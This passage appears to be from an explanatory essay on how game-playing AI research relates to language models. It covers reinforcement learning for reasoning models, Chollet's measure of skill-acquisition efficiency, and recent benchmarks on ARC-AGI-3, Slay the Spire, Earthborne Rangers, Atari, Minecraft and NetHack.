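$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. If two answers out of eight are correct and a correct one earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every word of the correct answers more likely, including any mistakes along the way, much as AlphaGo's early self-play training rewarded every move of a won game. PPO's clipped ratio limits the size of the change.

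One version of DeepSeek's model, trained this way without first imitating worked examples, improved from about 16% to 71% on a difficult American mathematics contest. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but without success. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game offers moves, and the team struggled to train a value function good enough to guide the search.

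The methods used to train reasoning models come only partly from research on games. PPO was tested on Atari games and simulated robots, but the rule for making rewarded actions more likely goes back to Ronald Williams's 1992 work on neural networks, which was not about games.

The idea of letting a program think for longer has a clearer link to games. Noam Brown, who helped build the poker program Libratus, joined OpenAI in 2023 to generalize such methods and worked on o1. He has said that 20 seconds of thought per hand improved a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer would have. Hubert and colleagues note that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also improved with more computing, both during training and when answering. But language-model researchers had already found in 2022 that models solved more problems when they wrote out intermediate steps, so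 poker was not the only source of the idea.

### The larger role of text prediction

Language models were the largest advance in AI of this period, and their main ingredients came from outside games research. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network most language models use, for translation in 2017. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, with no reward, opponent or score. That training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, while the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 60, less than 2% as much.

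Reinforcement learning would have been nearly useless for language models that had not first learned to predict text. A model that chose at random among 100,000 pieces of text would produce a particular ten-piece answer about once in $10^{50}$ attempts. Like an untrained agent in Montezuma's Revenge, it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because one side wins every game of Go, however badly both play.

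Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown since InstructGPT. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had taken about as much computing as text prediction. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained without it solved at least as many problems if they were allowed enough attempts, which suggests that it mainly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has. A team at Nvidia reported the same year that longer reinforcement learning produced solutions the original model never found.

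## Tests on games a system was not built to play

François Chollet, who had called milestone matches a matter of public relations, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a game doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can raise a program's score without making it any better at handling something new. They can write their own knowledge of the game into the program or give it almost unlimited practice. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which members of the public learned to beat within days despite all its practice.

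Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, each task in a test adds to the system's score an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty is high when a task differs a lot from what the system has practised. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game, with a difficulty of 0.5 for both. If prior knowledge and experience add up to 0.2 for one system and 1.0 for the other, dividing the difficulty by these totals gives scores of 2.5 and 0.5. Chollet defines these quantities using the length of the shortest programs for a task, which nobody can calculate in practice, so the formula is mainly useful as a guide to designing tests.

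Skill that takes a lot of practice to acquire can still be useful. YouTube uses less data because MuZero learned video compression, however much practice that took. But predicting how a system will do on a new task requires knowing how it became good at the old one, and a match result doesn't include that information.

### Unknown rules and generated levels

In 2005 Michael Genesereth and colleagues at Stanford University started a yearly contest in general game playing. The organizers wrote each game's rules in a logical language, and programs received them only shortly before play began, so programmers couldn't build in openings or piece values. CadiaPlayer, an Icelandic program, won in 2007 and 2008 using Monte Carlo tree search, which needs only the rules of a game.

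Togelius and colleagues later set up a similar contest for simple video games. In its best-known track, programs could simulate future play but had only 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

Both contests mainly rewarded good search. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reusing a procedure and reusing a trained network. A general game player reuses its procedure, but what it works out about one game usually doesn't help in the next. DreamerV3, a learning agent, also reuses its procedure. It handled more than 150 tasks with the same learning settings but trained a separate network for each.

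Another approach was to keep the game and change the levels. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released CoinRun, in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others, unlike in the standard Atari experiment. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones, and some of the gap remained even after training on 16,000. Procgen, released later, has 16 games with generated levels, and in some of them agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

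Good results on new levels didn't prove that an agent had learned the intended goal. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward during training. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a 2022 study, trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

### What the harness adds

Part of Chollet's objection doesn't apply to general-purpose models, since their developers didn't build them around one game. But their training text includes rule books, strategy guides and years of players' discussions. They also need a harness, the software that turns a game into inputs a model can read and its outputs into moves. A good result could come from the harness, from knowledge in the training text or from the model's own play. The best way to separate their effects is to change one and keep the others fixed.

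Pokémon shows how easily people can confuse a model's ability with the help it gets from its harness, the software that connects it to the game. In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a 1990s role-playing game in which the player explores towns and caves and trains creatures to fight. Joel Zhang, an independent engineer, built the harness and broadcast the run. The harness read facts such as the player's position from the game's memory and kept a text map of explored areas. Gemini could also call on copies of itself with special instructions for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. The first run took about 813 hours, and Zhang was still changing the harness during it. A second run with the finished harness took about half as long.

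Earlier that year, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won only three of the eight badges in the companion game, Pokémon Red, with a much simpler harness. Many viewers treated the two runs as a contest between the models, although Zhang warned against this. A fairer comparison is between two OpenAI models that played Pokémon Red in another developer's harness. The older model, o3, took about 18,000 steps to finish, and GPT-5 took about 6,500. Since both had much the same help, most of that improvement probably came from the model.

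Knowledge from training text could also mislead the model. At one point Gemini spent a long time looking for tea to give a guard, but the tea exists only in a later remake of the game.

Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle launched in August 2025, gives models much less help. In its first chess tournament, eight models received the position as text, with no chess engine and no list of legal moves. A model that failed to name a legal move in four attempts lost the game, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, lost all four of its games this way. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, commentated on the match and guessed that o3 was playing at about 1,200 and Grok 4 at about 800, both ratings typical of casual players. The models had been trained on a vast amount of text about chess, so their problem was keeping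 track of the board and calculating.

Game Arena later added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing and accusation. Because the models play each other, they can't saturate the benchmark by reaching a maximum score. But a rating only compares a model with the others in the arena.

The clearest measurement of a harness's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organization that Chollet co-founded. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the actions do and what the aim is. They require no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and counting, and people can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. Six months later ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for one model with two harnesses:

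| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness that preserves reasoning | Cost, standard harness | Cost, harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Neither description includes game-specific help like the route-finder Zhang gave Gemini. With the standard harness, the model was apparently losing its earlier work and having to redo it. This harness made Astra look much worse than it was, while Zhang's may have flattered Gemini.

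Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. According to ARC Prize, it reduced each unfamiliar game to a few logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. This is close to what Chollet had asked for, because the games were new and the test compared Astra's efficiency with people's. But nobody outside OpenAI can work out the denominator of his formula. The company may have trained Astra on many similar puzzles, and the score would look the same.

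### Slay the Spire and its sequel

In Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower and fights with a deck of cards that grows along the way. A single defeat ends the run. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) presents results from SpireClimb, Epoch AI's benchmark based on the game. The models play by clicking on the screen and must keep going for a long time without help.

In six months the leading models went from barely being able to win to winning over 90% of runs at the base difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. But at the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won only 20% of its runs and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best human players win 85%.

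Slay the Spire is nearly a decade old, so the models had probably been trained on plenty of advice about it. Epoch AI therefore also tested them on Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, twice its rate in the original. That setting is easier, though, and the best human players win about 95% of the time there. The result makes it unlikely that Astra relied only on memorized advice about particular cards. General knowledge of the series may still have helped, because the sequel keeps the same core loop, as *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* explains.

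A hobbyist's program, described in 8e9f's *Amber Eye*, gives a very different picture of how hard the original is. It learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, starting with almost no knowledge of the game, and trained for about a month on a desktop computer.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Amber Eye |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for this game | Whatever its general training contained | 13.8 million games of self-play |
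| How it plays | Clicks on the screen | Connects to the game through a modification and searches about 262,000 positions per move |
| Wins at the hardest difficulty | 17% | 90 out of 100 |
| What else it can do | Write software, solve mathematics problems and play other games | Nothing |

Amber Eye's win rate was measured over 100 games, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, and it may or may not be better than the best people. It also played only one of the game's characters. Even so, it is far ahead of Astra, but its skill is the kind that Chollet said developers could get through extensive training. At an hour a game, a person would need over 1,500 years to play as many games as it did in training. In the sequel, a research system called AlphaDefect has done nearly as well, winning 80% of its runs at the Ascension 10 difficulty level. That figure comes from an interview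 with one of its makers, *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル* (Kaneko, 2026).

Specialized training on a home computer can therefore still beat a model that cost far more to train, if someone writes a fast simulator for the game. Astra's 17% is arguably more surprising, since Astra needed no simulator or practice games.

### Whether models learn from practice

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models get better at a new game after losing, as people usually do. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision would explain little of a poor result.

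Under the current rules in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the first five in-game days ten times. Each playthrough would take an experienced person two to four hours. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and the score is the better of the last two, out of 21 objectives. The model's weights don't change. When the conversation gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary, so the model has to write notes to keep specific lessons.

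The first results were poor. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept scoring about the same, even over 30 playthroughs. Their main weakness was basic tactics. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, which left them with fewer than eight rounds a day.

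The models also tended to stick with a few kinds of deck, although the choice of deck can double the best possible score. With an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later, more detailed guide helped more. The models therefore had trouble both writing good notes and using good notes that someone else had written.

Within months, however, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile page for one of the benchmark's researchers. It exploited a single overpowered card, as the best human tester had. Epoch AI called this legitimate but banned the card because it let players skip most of the tactics the benchmark is meant to test. The ban is reasonable, but finding the strongest card is also part of learning a game, so the scores no longer reflect one real discovery.

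The researchers separate learning from initial skill by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score in a separate run of two. In July the difference was around zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou then identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so models had gone from no visible learning to nearly human learning in about five months.

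The comparison with people is approximate. Thirteen people completed the human test, and Epoch AI measured their learning as the difference between their first two playthroughs and their scored ones. The participants knew that the early games didn't count, which could exaggerate their improvement. A model's score in the short run, by contrast, came from playing as well as it could from the start.

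The harness also matters here. Changing only how long the conversation could get before the software summarized it moved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, thought the set-up was holding the models back. It found that their notes were full of anecdotes and contained unresolved contradictions, and suggested making the models reorganize them regularly. Epoch AI refused, because it wants to know whether a model will keep good notes without being told to. Both positions make sense, since the audit was about what a model could learn with the best support, while the benchmark measures what it learns with very little.

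EBR-bench comes closest of these tests to measuring the efficiency Chollet cared about. Ten playthroughs would take a person 20 to 40 hours, while DQN practised each Atari game for the equivalent of 38 days.

### Atari for general-purpose models

Card and text games give a model time to think and don't require it to follow moving objects. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 fast Atari games, where following movement matters more. Each run lasts 30 seconds of game time, and the game pauses while the model thinks. The model sees the current screen, its last three turns and the last three turns that earned a reward. It then chooses one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second.

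Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best among the general-purpose models, and random play came near the bottom. But agents trained with PPO on a single game were available for 16 of the games, and they came first in 14. Each had practised its game extensively, while the general-purpose models had only a description of the rules and half a minute to play.

The team also asked the models questions about short sequences of frames to find out where they went wrong. The models identified objects correctly 61% to 100% of the time but answered questions about motion correctly only 47% to 74% of the time. Some of those questions had two or three possible answers, so the weakest results may be little better than guessing. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, GPT-5.4 described a blue car as being to the chicken's right when the car had already passed to the left. Earlier frames in the input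 showed the car on the right.

More memory made models more likely to repeat spatial mistakes. When the team asked models again about spatial relations they had got wrong, the error persisted 39% of the time with the full history and 11% of the time with only the current frame. In Breakout, an older Gemini model did nothing in almost half of its later turns when it received the whole history, compared with under 1% when it received a short selection. The harness that preserved everything had greatly helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so no single design is best for every model and game.

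These figures date from early 2026 and probably understate what the best models can do now. All of the models tested came out before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and results on ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench changed completely with that newer generation. But the games were paused while the models chose their moves, so even a model that beat the specialized agents under these rules might lose in real time because it would respond too slowly to reach the ball.

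### Playing by writing programs

A model that is too slow to control a game directly can write a program to do it. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (October 2026) report an example in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. They put four copies of Gemini 4 Argon in a new, randomly generated Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. To do this, a player has to make tools, build a portal to a second world, collect materials there, find an underground stronghold, travel to a third world and destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon.

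The agents wrote 2,783 programs and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They had iron tools within 14 minutes and reached the dragon's world after about 13½ hours, then spent another 13 hours destroying the crystals. Without assigned roles, they divided the work through the game's chat, shared what they had learned and recovered each other's belongings after deaths. Playing on the Easy difficulty, they died 605 times, or about once every 2.7 minutes.

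Each agent controlled its player through Mineflayer, a free library for writing Minecraft bots. Mineflayer provides the type and position of nearby blocks and creatures as data and has ready-made commands for digging, crafting and fighting, so the agents never had to recognize a tree on the screen or aim with a mouse. By default, it also reports blocks hidden underground, which a human player would have to dig to find. Gemini's training data presumably included many guides to beating the dragon as well.

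The interface and the guides would not have been enough alone, since earlier language-model agents had Mineflayer or something like it. Those agents usually also had planners or lessons that researchers had designed for Minecraft. Faldor and colleagues provided no such planners or lessons, so the models themselves had to keep to one plan for more than a day, fix their own programs and recover from hundreds of failures. Because this was a single run, it shows that such a team can win but not how often it would.

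Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2025, learned to play Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It received only the screen image as input and acted with a mouse and keyboard. It first trained a network to predict how the picture changes after each action, then practised inside the network's simulation of the game, without playing the real game during training. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long tests and found a diamond in 0.7%.

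The Gemini agents got much further than Dreamer 4. However, Dreamer 4 had to learn to see and move, which Mineflayer handled for the Gemini agents, and it couldn't read a guide. Its method might suit a robot, because there are recordings of kitchens but no software library that lists every object in one. The Gemini run is more relevant to office work and programming, where software already provides information in a form that programs can use.

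The dungeon game NetHack makes it harder to divide the credit between model and harness. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. In January Kenny had been convinced that a model could win only with a meticulously handcrafted harness, but Astra wrote its own, including helper programs for tedious tasks and a memory kept in files. Kenny didn't write or even read the code, so this harness is part of the model's achievement. The model was allowed to look things up, even in the game's source code, so the win is weak evidence of how well it would play an undocumented game.

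Writing a program to play a game works less well against programs by people who have done this for years. In StarSkirmish, each model gets one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, and can test it in practice games. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports that the best model, again Astra, won only 7% of its games against the three strongest programs written by people. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against strong opponents. An hour is very little time for this task, so the test may measure the models' speed more than the limit of what they could write.

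### From high scores to instructions and long periods

DeepMind, which became famous for agents that maximized a score, has since built agents that try to do what a person asks. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is built on Gemini and plays many commercial three-dimensional games. Like the first SIMA, it plays from what is on the screen. In one demonstration, someone told it to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, and it inferred that this meant the red house.

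Success here means carrying out the request, so an agent that ignored it and won the game would have failed. Atari agents could not be tested this way because they could not understand requests, and the score was their only information about the aim.

SIMA 2 also uses one network for all its games, so it can reuse what it has learned in other games as well as the learning method. DeepMind reported that it completed about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA and could follow instructions in games that were not part of its training. In a new game, it can practise on tasks that Gemini invents while another model judges its attempts. It therefore doesn't need a built-in score, but its learning is limited by how well the judge can tell success from failure. DeepMind acknowledged that SIMA 2 still had a short memory and struggled with tasks that took many steps.

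DeepMind formed a partnership on EVE Online to study memory and long tasks. In the game, thousands of players mine, trade and fight in one shared universe. Alliances plan campaigns over months, and players cannot recover a lost ship. The game has no final level and no single score, and conditions keep changing because other players run most of the economy. An agent that stopped learning after training, as AlphaGo and OpenAI Five did during their matches, would gradually become outdated.

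DeepMind is only beginning its work with EVE Online, and the results will be difficult to evaluate because the game lacks much of the speed and clear scoring that drew researchers to games. When a plan takes months to play out, researchers can repeat the test only a few times unless the offline copy of the game runs much faster than the real one. Even then, they have to decide whether an agent that got rich did better than one that kept its allies.
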